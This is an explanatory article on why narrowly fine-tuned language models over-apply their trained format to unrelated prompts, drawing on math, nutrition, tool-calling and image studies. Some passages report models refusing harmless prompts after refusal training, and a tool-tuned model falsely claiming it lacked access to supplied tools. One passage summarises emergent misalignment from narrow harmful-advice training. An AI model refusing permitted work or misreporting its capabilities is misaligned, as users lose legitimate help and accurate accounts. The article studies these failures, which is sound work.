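# Why a language model fine-tuned only on math problems may treat other questions as math

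## What does fine-tuning teach a model besides the task itself?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means further training an existing language model on example prompts, each paired with the response the model should give. Developers use it to make a general model better at a particular job, such as solving math problems or writing code. In narrow fine-tuning, every example comes from one family of tasks. A model trained this way usually improves at the task, but it may also answer other prompts as though they belonged to that task. For example, a model fine-tuned only on math word problems may respond to a question about literature with a calculation and a number.

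### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the prediction again.

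Models acquire this ability in pretraining, where they repeatedly predict the next token in billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model also gains a good deal of knowledge this way. It cannot reliably complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* unless its parameters encode some information about Virginia Woolf.

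Pretraining produces a base model, which can answer questions but often doesn't. If a prompt contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and ends in "A:", "Charles" is a likely next token because the web has many questions followed by answers. Without such a cue, an answer is less certain. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A list of quiz questions is a plausible document, so the model may well have learned that Paris is the capital of France and still write more questions instead of the answer.

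SFT on a broad collection of instructions and responses, usually called instruction tuning, corrects this, and the same prompt then yields Paris. Narrow fine-tuning is the same procedure with much less varied data. It can start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. In either case, the starting model is the parent model. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) also uses this term, and the 7-billion-parameter math models in that study all had an instruction-tuned parent.

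### The quantity that training minimizes

SFT works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how improbable the model finds the example responses. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write it as an average over the k examples in the training data:

L(θ) = (1/k) · Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | promptᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model assigns to the whole response given the prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token adds a separate term to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a token given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so most of the loss comes from tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

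Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but the RLHF Book explains that developers mask the prompt during SFT, so only the response tokens count and the model does not learn to predict users' questions. The formula gives the same weight to punctuation as to tokens that matter for correctness, and it includes nothing about prompts outside the training data.

### A training example

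Researchers often fine-tune models on math using GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from the AI company OpenAI. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), people wrote the problems and the worked solutions, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The dataset's card on Hugging Face, *Grade School Math 8K*, lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. In the card's sample problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find how many she sold altogether.

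The answer has three lines. The first is `Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May.` The second adds up the two months in the same format, with `<<48+24=72>>` in the middle. The last is only `#### 72`.

Some habits are easy to see, such as writing a short sentence for each step, putting the calculation in double angle brackets, and ending with a line that has four hash marks and a bare number. Cobbe and colleagues inserted the brackets automatically so that a calculator could overwrite the digits after the equals sign at test time, since their models often got arithmetic wrong. They gave the brackets no special treatment during training, writing that the annotations and the rest of the solution "are all just tokens".

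Fine-tuning also teaches habits that are easier to miss. Every response in the 7,473 training examples is in English, runs to a few lines, and treats the prompt as a set of quantities to combine. The right answer is never a person's name, a paragraph of advice or a request for clarification.

### Skill, format and task selection

Fine-tuning on math problems can teach a model several things at once. The intended one is arithmetic skill, which includes recognizing that "half as many" requires division. The model also learns a format, which is everything the responses in the fine-tuning data share, such as length, layout, language, answer markers and the habit of calculating. The training can also affect task selection, the model's implicit choice of what kind of answer a prompt calls for, which is separate from its skill at producing that answer.

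The notion of a learned format used here comes from *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines format as the characteristics that the fine-tuning sequences share, as distinct from semantic content, which is the relation between a particular input and its correct output. In its main example, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". The format is the restriction to those two words. To isolate it, the researchers shuffled the labels at random, which kept the format but destroyed the link between inputs and correct answers.

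In one experiment, models reproduced the answer format of the math dataset GSM8K far more reliably than they solved its problems. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and used it to steer larger models that had never trained on the dataset. At each token, they took the difference between the small model's scores after and before fine-tuning and added it to the large model's scores. More than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions stated the final answer after four hash marks, as GSM8K's own solutions do, but the 13-billion-parameter model got just 43.9% of the answers right and the 70-billion-parameter model 53.9%.

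However, the format can't be cleanly separated from the skill. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final number without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The written steps are part of the format, but they also help the model get the right answer, so a developer cannot simply strip the format from the data and keep the skill. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) counts answer formatting and step-by-step style among the things that SFT can usefully teach for reasoning tasks. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on later stages of training, goes further and sums up SFT as teaching "form".

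Task selection is harder to see in the data, because every GSM8K prompt calls for the same kind of answer. Tang and colleagues offer a way to write it down. They treat a response as the outcome of inferring a domain d from the prompt, such as math or nutrition, and then answering within that domain:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_d p(answer | prompt, d) · p(d | prompt)

The factor p(answer | prompt, d) corresponds to skill within a domain, and p(d | prompt) to task selection. Suppose that fine-tuning raised the probability of the math domain for a question about a play from almost zero to 0.9. The model would then mostly respond with calculations, even if its answers within the literature domain were as good as before. Tang and colleagues adopt this split as a simplifying assumption for their proofs, and a real network need not contain a separate part that chooses a domain. Still, a wrong answer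 can come from poor skill within a domain or from poor task selection. The base model that responded to a question about France with more questions is an example of poor task selection before any fine-tuning.

The loss does little to determine how the model chooses which task to perform. A model that calculates only when given a word problem and one that calculates in response to any input will have the same loss on GSM8K if they solve word problems equally well.

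### Over-application

Over-application means using the learned format on a query that does not call for it. The clearest cases involve an unrelated query, meaning a prompt from outside the task family used in fine-tuning, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?" or "How many moons does Mars have?" The outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Query | Ordinary answer | Only the answer marker carries over | The calculation carries over too |
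|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote Hamlet? | William Shakespeare. | William Shakespeare wrote Hamlet. `#### 1` | Hamlet has 5 acts with 4 scenes each, so there are 5*4 = `<<5*4=20>>`20 scenes. `#### 20` |
| How many moons does Mars have? | Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos. | Mars has 2 moons. `#### 2` | Mars has 2 moons on each side, so it has 2*2 = `<<2*2=4>>`4 moons. `#### 4` |

As the middle column suggests, a model can over-apply what it learned to different degrees. Hewitt and colleagues found the four hash marks at the end of otherwise ordinary answers from a model trained on GSM8K.

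The question about Mars is a harder test than the one about Hamlet. "Who" is a strong sign that the answer is a person, so a number is plainly out of place. But many word problems end with "how many", and the answer to the Mars question is in fact a number. Unlike the problem about Natalia's clips, the Mars question supplies no quantities to combine, so the model has to recall the number and give it without calculating anything. A model could pass the Hamlet test merely by reacting to the word "who" and still invent a calculation about moons.

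This test is also harder to grade. A script that checks only the final number would accept `#### 2` whether the model had recalled the fact or had reached 2 through a made-up sum, so someone has to read the whole response.

### Failures that resemble it

Memorizing the training set is a different problem from over-application. A model that has memorized GSM8K does well on the 7,473 training problems and worse on new problems of the same kind. Over-application shows up on other kinds of prompts, and can affect a model that solves new word problems very well. Overfitting doesn't reliably mean poor performance even on the math task. When Cobbe and colleagues ran a 6-billion-parameter model through the training data 100 times, its loss on test problems soon showed overfitting, yet the share it solved at the first attempt kept rising. A model would show both failures if it answered the Hamlet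 question by reciting the GSM8K solution about Natalia's clips.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s. Despite the name, a model can get worse at a task without losing the knowledge behind it, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) emphasizes. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which accuracy on an earlier task dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps, and concludes that the knowledge had survived. A model that over-applies its math training can show the same kind of drop. A test that looks for the word "Shakespeare" marks the answer wrong whether the model has lost the name or has calculated the number of scenes instead.

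Researchers use the term "forgetting" in different ways. Tang and colleagues count it as forgetting when their nutrition model responds to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value, because the parent model could respond appropriately and the fine-tuned one does not. That is reasonable if knowing what kind of answer to give is an ability. But the example doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model could still give the right answer with a different prompt.

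Stating false facts is another separate failure. A model can answer "Mars has four moons", which is false but shows no sign of GSM8K, or "Mars has 2 moons. `#### 2`", which is true but in GSM8K's format. Both failures occur together when the habit of calculating leads a model to make up quantities to calculate with, as in the last column of the table. A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up their confident style without their accuracy, a known weakness that the AI company Thinking Machines describes in *On-Policy Distillation*.

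### Training on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GSM8K trains the model to imitate solutions that people wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. For a math problem, the grader can be a short program that compares the final number with the correct one. A low score does not show which step went wrong, so RL is slower than imitation.

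On-policy training means training a model on responses it generated. RL usually works this way, but SFT can too. For example, Thinking Machines had Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then mixed those answers into the model's further training. Fine-tuning on the human-written GSM8K solutions is off-policy because the model didn't generate them.

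## What does a narrowly trained model do with an unrelated question?

Some of the clearest measurements of over-application come from models trained to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-4-E4B-it, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on 40,000 English meal descriptions to estimate each meal's carbohydrates, fat, protein and energy. The training reduced the mean absolute error across the four quantities from 35.3 to 16.4 on new English meals. It also produced the carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" mentioned earlier.

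### The nutrition models

To find out how common such replies were, the researchers used IFEval, a benchmark of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. They inserted each request into their nutrition prompt where the meal description normally goes. On average, the parent models recognized that the input wasn't food 98.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned models. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, from 99.6% to 10.7%.

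The prompt around the inserted text describes the model as a nutrition assistant and includes an instruction to check first what kind of input it has received. If the input has nothing to do with food, the model is supposed to say so, invent no meal and set all four numbers to zero. This instruction was in the prompt during both training and testing, but the fine-tuned models still mostly produced nutrition estimates. This is probably because the training inputs were all meals, so the instruction about irrelevant input never affected the correct response.

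The same prompt also limits what we can conclude from the result. Apart from the inserted request, the model sees the same text that came with every training example, nearly all of it related to nutrition. A bare question would probably be an easier test, but these figures don't show how often the models would answer "Who wrote Hamlet?" with grams of protein if the prompt didn't mention food.

A second test used 2,018 meal descriptions in languages other than English. The English prompt asked for an explanation in the language of the description. After fine-tuning, the share of replies that complied fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, but the error in the nutrition estimates for these meals also fell, from 85.6 to 59.6. The fine-tuned models apparently still got useful information from the descriptions, but they explained their estimates in English, as in their training.

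For both tests, a script searched the replies for phrases such as "contributes about", which the prompt recommends for listing what each part of a meal adds. Such a phrase counted as a sign of an invented estimate if the request wasn't about food, and as a sign that the model had replied in English if the description was in another language. This method is crude because the script could miss an invented estimate in different words, and a parent model that wrote a requested essay would pass without pointing out that an essay isn't food. But it checks directly for the learned format, which most benchmarks don't.

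### The math models

Tang and colleagues also tested eight publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned on English mathematical reasoning. The developers had started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 11.3% to 56.0%. The fine-tuned models also solved more of the problems in MathIF, which adds constraints such as "no capital letters" to math questions, but followed the constraints less often.

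| Test | What the score counts | Parent models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | General requests for which the response meets every condition | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| MathIF, correctness | Math problems with the right answer | 40.6% | 65.0% |
| MathIF, constraints | Math problems for which the response meets every constraint | 50.1% | 21.3% |
| MGSM | Translated GSM8K problems for which the response uses the word for "answer" in the right language | 90.6% | 50.2% |

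Of these tests, only IFEval consists mostly of queries unrelated to math, and a response can fail it without containing any math, for example by leaving out a required keyword. MathIF and MGSM use only math problems and measure whether the model can adapt how it answers to the prompt. The MGSM score in the table does not depend on whether the numerical answer is correct.

Overlong or repetitive responses explain little of the drop on MathIF. At most 3.7% of the fine-tuned models' responses there ran out of tokens, got stuck in repetition or were too long for the researchers' next processing step.

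One MathIF problem is to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1, writing only in lowercase letters. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept to lowercase but made arithmetic mistakes and got −8x + 3. OpenThinker2-32B, which other developers had fine-tuned from that model, got the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but no longer followed the lowercase instruction. It began its sentences with capitals and called the remainder R(x).

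Math models can also calculate an answer when a math problem makes no sense. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, altered more than 1,000 problems so that each contained a flaw. In one, Zaid spends two-thirds of a $6,000 salary on rent, donates three-quarters of the rest and then gives $700 to a daughter, although only $500 remains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 89% of the original problems but scored 0.27 out of 1 for pointing out the flaws in the altered ones. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 86% and scored 0.43. The two models differ in more than their math fine-tuning, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a habit of calculating with whatever quantities the prompt contains.

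### A greeting to VibeThinker-1.5B

VibeThinker-1.5B is a small model for competition math and programming. Its model card, WeiboAI's *VibeThinker-1.5B*, reports a score of 74.4 on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0 for the first DeepSeek R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters. The card advises against using the model for anything other than competition math and programming.

At least one user tried greeting *VibeThinker-1.5B*. A thread on the model's Hugging Face discussion page has a Chinese title that begins with "hello?" and complains that some of the model's behavior is absurd, even for a reasoning model. A comment in the thread calls the model clearly overfitted. WeiboAI replied in English that the model had no training for general conversation and was "biased towards responding from a problem-solving perspective". In Chinese, the developers denied that this was overfitting, saying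 that they had strictly decontaminated the training data by removing test problems and that the model could solve math and programming problems it had never seen.

The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what "overfitting" means. If it means memorizing the training problems, the developers have the better case, since a model that had only memorized them would not do so well on AIME 2025. But researchers also use the word for a model that has adapted too closely to one kind of task, and in that sense the comment is reasonable. The developers' own phrase, "a bias towards problem-solving", fairly describes poor task selection.

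It is less clear that fine-tuning caused the behavior. The developers say they started from a math-only base model, which may never have been able to handle a greeting properly. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and either stage could have caused the fault. They also warn that quantized versions, which store parameters at lower precision to save memory, may do worse in conversation. Sending the same greeting to the base model would show whether it already had the problem.

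### Tools, digits and one-word answers

The same failure appears in models that call tools. A tool call is a structured request that makes software run a function, such as a calculator or a calendar search. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, includes 240 prompts where none of the supplied functions suits the request, so the model should not call any. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that Qwen3-4B correctly called no function on 213 of these prompts before fine-tuning on tool use and on 180 afterwards. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of correct responses fell from 81.2% to 35.4%. Falcon3-3B's share barely changed, but it was only 34.6% before fine-tuning.

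In the failures the researchers sampled, Qwen3-4B picked the function whose topic was closest to the request. It called a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest, and it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a gene variant when asked for a lion's dominant genetic trait. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives a similar example of a fine-tuned model that called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

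Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the needless calls to their training data. It included 14,999 examples from public collections, all with a tool call, and no examples in which a tool matched the topic of a request but could not do the job. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B still called no tools on another set of requests, which mentioned office matters but asked for no action, so it hadn't learned to call a tool in response to everything. It made needless calls when a request looked like one that needed a tool, much as a question about the moons of Mars looks more like a word problem than a question about Hamlet does.

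The same model learned the opposite habit from a different selection of data. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on an unfiltered mix that included about 780 examples with stock refusals, such as a statement that the model had no access to the necessary tools. The trained model answered 374 of 400 simple programming-function prompts without calling a tool, although every prompt required a call and the parent model had always made one. In 255 of those cases, it wrote that it had no access to the tool supplied in the prompt. It succeeded 99.4% of the time on new tasks of the kind the researchers had designed for training, so a test on those tasks alone would have missed the problem.

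A model fine-tuned on one image task can recognize the object in an unrelated picture and still give the kind of answer it was trained to give. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they showed it a photograph of an airplane and asked it to choose the object's name from a list of ten that included "airplane", it replied, "The airplane is 8."

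A model can also carry over the length of its training answers. In an example from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a user asks InstructBLIP, another image model, whether something in a picture is unusual and requests a detailed explanation. The model replies only "yes". InstructBLIP was trained on natural conversation as well as short answers, so it wasn't narrowly fine-tuned. The researchers attribute the short reply partly to training prompts that didn't indicate how long an answer should be. Varied training data may therefore not prevent this problem if the prompts don't indicate which format applies.

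### From a wrong answer to a wrong wrapping

These cases differ in how much of the proper answer survives.

| Degree | What happens to the proper answer | Observed case |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The trained task replaces it | A carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" |
| Large | Part of it appears, mixed with the trained output | "The airplane is 8." |
| Moderate | It is too short for the request | "yes" in place of a detailed explanation |
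| Slight | It is correct but has the wrong wrapping | The right polynomial remainder, with forbidden capital letters |

In a math model, the full version of this failure would look like the invented reply about the scenes in Hamlet. The tests of the eight math models don't measure how often such replies occur, so the models' lower scores could come mostly from slight failures, such as ignoring a request for lowercase. Those would annoy the user but leave most answers usable.

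### Why accuracy is not enough

Tang and colleagues tested eight coding models. One of them, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-14B, scored 73.4 percentage points lower than its parent model on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage and an earlier conversation. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model misread the passages, wrote programs instead of answers, or buried the right answers in other text.

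The form of a question can change a model's score even on math problems. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that two math-tuned models did slightly worse on GSM8K when the problems were multiple choice. Arithmetic skill can't fully explain the drop, because the problems require the same arithmetic in both formats.

Kovalenko and Redchych separated format from ability in one case by grading the same answers twice. The benchmark's official software found no valid tool call in any answer from the untuned Phi-4-mini. The model therefore scored 0% on every category that needed a call and 100% on the prompts that needed none, because the software treats an unreadable call as no call. But many of its answers did contain a call, typically written as Python code in the middle of an explanation. Grading those answers more leniently raised the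 score on one group of call prompts from 0% to 24.7%. After fine-tuning, the official score was 74.5%, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from format alone. Format can also make a fine-tuned model look less able than it is, when it gives a correct answer in a form that the grader rejects.

### Counting the learned format

A better test counts how often the learned format appears in responses to unrelated prompts, before and after fine-tuning:

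increase in over-application = share of the fine-tuned model's responses with the learned format − share of the parent's responses with it

On the 240 prompts with unsuitable functions, Qwen3-4B made needless calls on 27 (11.3%) before fine-tuning and 60 (25%) afterwards. Without the first measurement, we would wrongly attribute all 60 to fine-tuning. General-purpose models also make this mistake. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models called irrelevant tools 19.8% of the time on average, and open-source models did so 37.5% of the time.

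For a model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a script could search its answers for the four hash marks, the double angle brackets and a bare number on the last line. A person, or another model with clear instructions, would need to check for calculations nobody asked for. Counting these features separately would help, because stray hash marks are a much smaller problem than an invented sum.

The prompts should range from greetings and "who" questions to questions with numeric answers, such as how many moons Mars has. Each should be tested once on its own and once inside the fine-tuning template, if there was one. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the template triggers the learned format. The nutrition study used only the template, so its results can't separate the template's effect from that of the fine-tuning itself.

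The test should also run at several points during training, because a single measurement at the end can miss an early benefit. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned only the layer that connects LLaVA's image encoder to its language model, one pass through a dataset of color photographs improved accuracy on other photograph datasets. Further passes led the model to give answers from its training set to unrelated images.

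Finally, evaluators need to grade the content of each response separately from its format. A model that gives a needless calculation instead of an answer may still be able to give the correct answer. Asking again with an explicit request for a name, or with a few sample questions and answers, can help show whether it can.

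## Why does training on one task change the answers to others?

The rules "always answer with a calculation" and "answer with a calculation if the prompt is a word problem" have the same loss on GSM8K, because they give the same response to every word problem. For the same reason, training or testing on more math problems would not tell them apart. In terms of the split between task selection and skill, the loss falls as p(math | prompt) rises for word problems, but it has no term for p(math | prompt) when the prompt is about Hamlet.

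Training doesn't penalize over-application, but that doesn't explain why it happens. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes calculations more probable after one prompt usually has some effect after others. If the model instead stored its responses in a table with one row per prompt, training on word problems wouldn't change the row for the Hamlet prompt.

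Some evidence also suggests that training tends to find the broader rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn harmful answers in one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, and then give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This changes the content of answers more than their format, but here too the training loss doesn't determine whether the model learns the narrow rule or the broader one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the financial advice with several learning-rate schedules to see whether any would keep the harm within finance. None did so to a meaningful degree. On sets of 200 or more questions, no run with a lower training loss than another run scored more than about four points higher than it on a 100-point safety scale.

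### The True/False experiment

The idea that a model can specialize in a format comes from a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues (presented at ICLR 2024). They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model from Google, on 2,490 examples of a True/False task, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on that task rose from 47.7% to 92.1%.

The researchers then gave the model other tasks, with one solved example in each prompt to show the right kind of answer. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to requests for a German translation were also "True" or "False". When the prompt asked for a one-sentence summary of a news article about Lewis Hamilton winning the Italian Grand Prix, the fine-tuned model replied "True". The parent model had written a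 summary, although it named the wrong race.

A second fine-tuning run, on multiple-choice science questions with the answers A, B, C and D, makes the role of format clearer.

| Test, with one solved example in the prompt | Parent model | After True/False training | After A/B/C/D training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (answers: True, False or Neither) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 0 |
| WiC (answers: True or False) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 0 |
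| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 17.6 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| English to German translation | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |

Scores on CB and WiC held up after the first kind of training but fell to zero after the second. A model that did not understand these tasks could still score well above zero by guessing "True" or "False", so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving valid answers.

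Wang and colleagues place this specialization at the very beginning of fine-tuning, and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes it as rapid and early. It is early in terms of steps, but each step used 64 examples, so by step 300 the model had gone through the 2,490 sentence pairs almost eight times. Three passes through GSM8K with the same batch size would take about 350 steps.

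### What the shuffled labels revealed

Wang and colleagues compared gradients to find out what the model learned first. A gradient lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. They computed one gradient with the correct labels and another on the same inputs with randomly shuffled labels, so the second gradient came from the format alone.

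They compared the two with cosine similarity:

cos(g, g_format) = (g · g_format) / (‖g‖ ‖g_format‖)

A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. At step 0, the value was close to 1, so the first update would have been almost the same if the labels had been nonsense. By step 400, it had dropped to about 0.2. Most of the drop came after step 300, around when the share of "True" and "False" replies leveled off.

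The model learns the answer format first because that reduces the loss most. Suppose the parent model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 1% each, so the correct word adds about 4.6 to the loss. If the model learns to give each word 50%, regardless of the sentence, that falls to 0.7. Learning which word is correct can then reduce the loss by at most another 0.7.

The experiment is a limited guide to math models. mT5 is an old model with no instruction tuning, and it was poor at most of the other tasks to begin with. The format is also extreme, because every response is one of two words. A GSM8K solution is much longer, and many of its words depend on the problem. A modern parent model already writes step-by-step solutions to word problems, so it has less format to learn. We should expect math training to change other answers more slowly and less completely than in this experiment.

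Results for other models suggest a milder effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 8B, whose architecture is closer to that of current chat models, to translate English into French. Its TriviaQA score fell from 44.7 to 37.1, while mT5 XXL's fell from 17.6 to almost zero after the same kind of training. But PaLM's score for translating English into German fell from 23.9 to 3.8. The damage was greatest where the prompts looked most like the training prompts. Sample outputs from mT5 show one way this can happen, since the model answered a request for German in French.

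Sun and Dredze (2024) found in *Amuro & Char* that the kind of training task also matters. They fine-tuned many checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model. Training on classification, where the answer is a label, cut scores on writing tasks by an average of 61.4%, while training on writing tasks changed classification scores by only 0.3%. Sun and Dredze attribute the difference partly to a bias toward simple solutions, since choosing among a few labels is easier than writing text. However, they graded classification by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model could not lose points by writing the wrong kind of answer. This makes the 0.3% figure weak evidence about over-application.

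### How one example affects another prompt

The PaLM result suggests that the effect depends on how similar two prompts are. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives a formula for this. Suppose the model takes one training step on prompt x_u with response y_u. The change in its log-probabilities for another prompt, x_o, is approximately

Δ log p(· | x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

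Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training response, so it shrinks as the model assigns more probability to that response. K measures how similarly the network processes the two prompts. It is the product of the gradients of the model's outputs for the two prompts, so it is large when the same parameters matter for both. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one.

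Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the network also assigned a higher probability to "4" when shown a 9, which has a similar shape. Its prediction for a picture of a 0 hardly changed.

Language models show a related effect. Ren trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 chat examples and tracked the probability of various responses to 500 of the prompts. For a given prompt, the answer to a different training question kept becoming more probable, though more slowly than the correct answer. Good answers from outside the training set rose in probability at first and then fell. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, where this work first appeared, offers the effect as a "hypothetical explanation" for some hallucinations. The experiment measured the probability of responses the researchers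 supplied, so it doesn't show how often a model would write a misplaced answer.

Refusals can spread in the same way. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "How to kill a python process". By the measure K, these prompts were very similar to the harmful ones throughout training. In the early and middle stages of training, the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would refuse even ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

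Lu and colleagues analyzed only the first token of each response, because later tokens depend heavily on it. Similarly, if a model fine-tuned on math starts its answer about Hamlet with "Hamlet has 5 acts", a calculation is a natural continuation. A small shift in the probabilities of the first few words can therefore change the whole response.

Fine-tuning seems to do little to separate prompts that the network already treats as similar. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared the full table of K values at the start of fine-tuning with the table at later points. The overall size of the values changed, but their pattern barely did, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. As an approximation, we can therefore treat the shared features as fixed during training.

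### A toy model of math-only training

A model with three adjustable numbers is enough to show how the spillover grows. Imagine that for each prompt, the model either treats it as math or answers it normally. The log-odds of treating it as math are

math prompts: u + a_m

factual questions: u + a_f

The number u applies to both kinds of prompt, a_m only to math prompts, and a_f only to factual questions. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. We start with u = 0, a_m = 0 and a_f = −3, so the model treats σ(0) = 50% of math prompts and σ(−3) = 4.7% of factual questions as math.

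Now we train on math prompts alone. If p_m = σ(u + a_m) is the probability of treating a math prompt as math, the loss is L = −log p_m and its gradient is

∂L/∂u = −(1 − p_m)

∂L/∂a_m = −(1 − p_m)

∂L/∂a_f = 0

Each step of gradient descent adds η(1 − p_m) to both u and a_m. They start equal and rise by the same amount, so each is always half of the log-odds for math prompts. a_f stays at −3 because the loss includes no factual questions.

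When the model treats 99% of math prompts as math, the log-odds for math prompts are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. The log-odds for factual questions are half of that minus 3, or 2.30 − 3 = −0.70, which gives a probability of 33%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Math prompts treated as math | Loss | u | Log-odds for factual questions | Factual questions treated as math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
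| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | −3.00 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 1.10 | −1.90 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2.30 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 3.45 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 1.61 | 83% |

Continuing to train after the model already does well on math prompts makes the spillover much worse. As p_m rises from 99% to 99.9%, the share of factual questions the model treats as math nearly doubles. This happens because the loss never quite reaches zero, so even when the model is almost always right, a little more confidence lowers the loss further, and half of that added confidence comes from raising u. The gradient shrinks as p_m approaches 1, which slows the process. With a constant learning rate, reaching 99.9% takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 99%.

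The spillover can also appear suddenly. Many systems always choose the most probable token. If the toy model always chose the more probable option, it would answer every factual question normally until u reached 3, where p_m is about 99.75%, and then treat all of them as math. A developer who looked only at the chosen answers would see no problem when p_m was 99% and a complete failure when it was 99.9%.

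The amount of spillover depends on how much the two kinds of prompt share. Suppose a factual question had only a fifth as much of the shared feature, making its log-odds 0.2u + a_f. When the model treated 99.9% of math prompts as math, it would treat 9% of these factual questions as math, compared with 61% in the table.

The toy model is an illustration, not a forecast for any real system. I chose the starting values by hand, and a real network has no single parameter that means "treat as math". The model also assumes that the training data contains only math. Factual examples would give a_f its own gradient.

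### Signs of a shared term in real models

The toy model matches one pattern in real training. When the loss L is small, u is about ½ ln(1/L), so each tenfold drop in the loss adds about 1.15 to the log-odds for factual questions. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that harmful answers to unrelated questions increased logarithmically as the training loss fell. The exceptions included runs in which the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, so it only weakly supports the toy model. But the pattern suggests that small improvements late in training can have large side effects.

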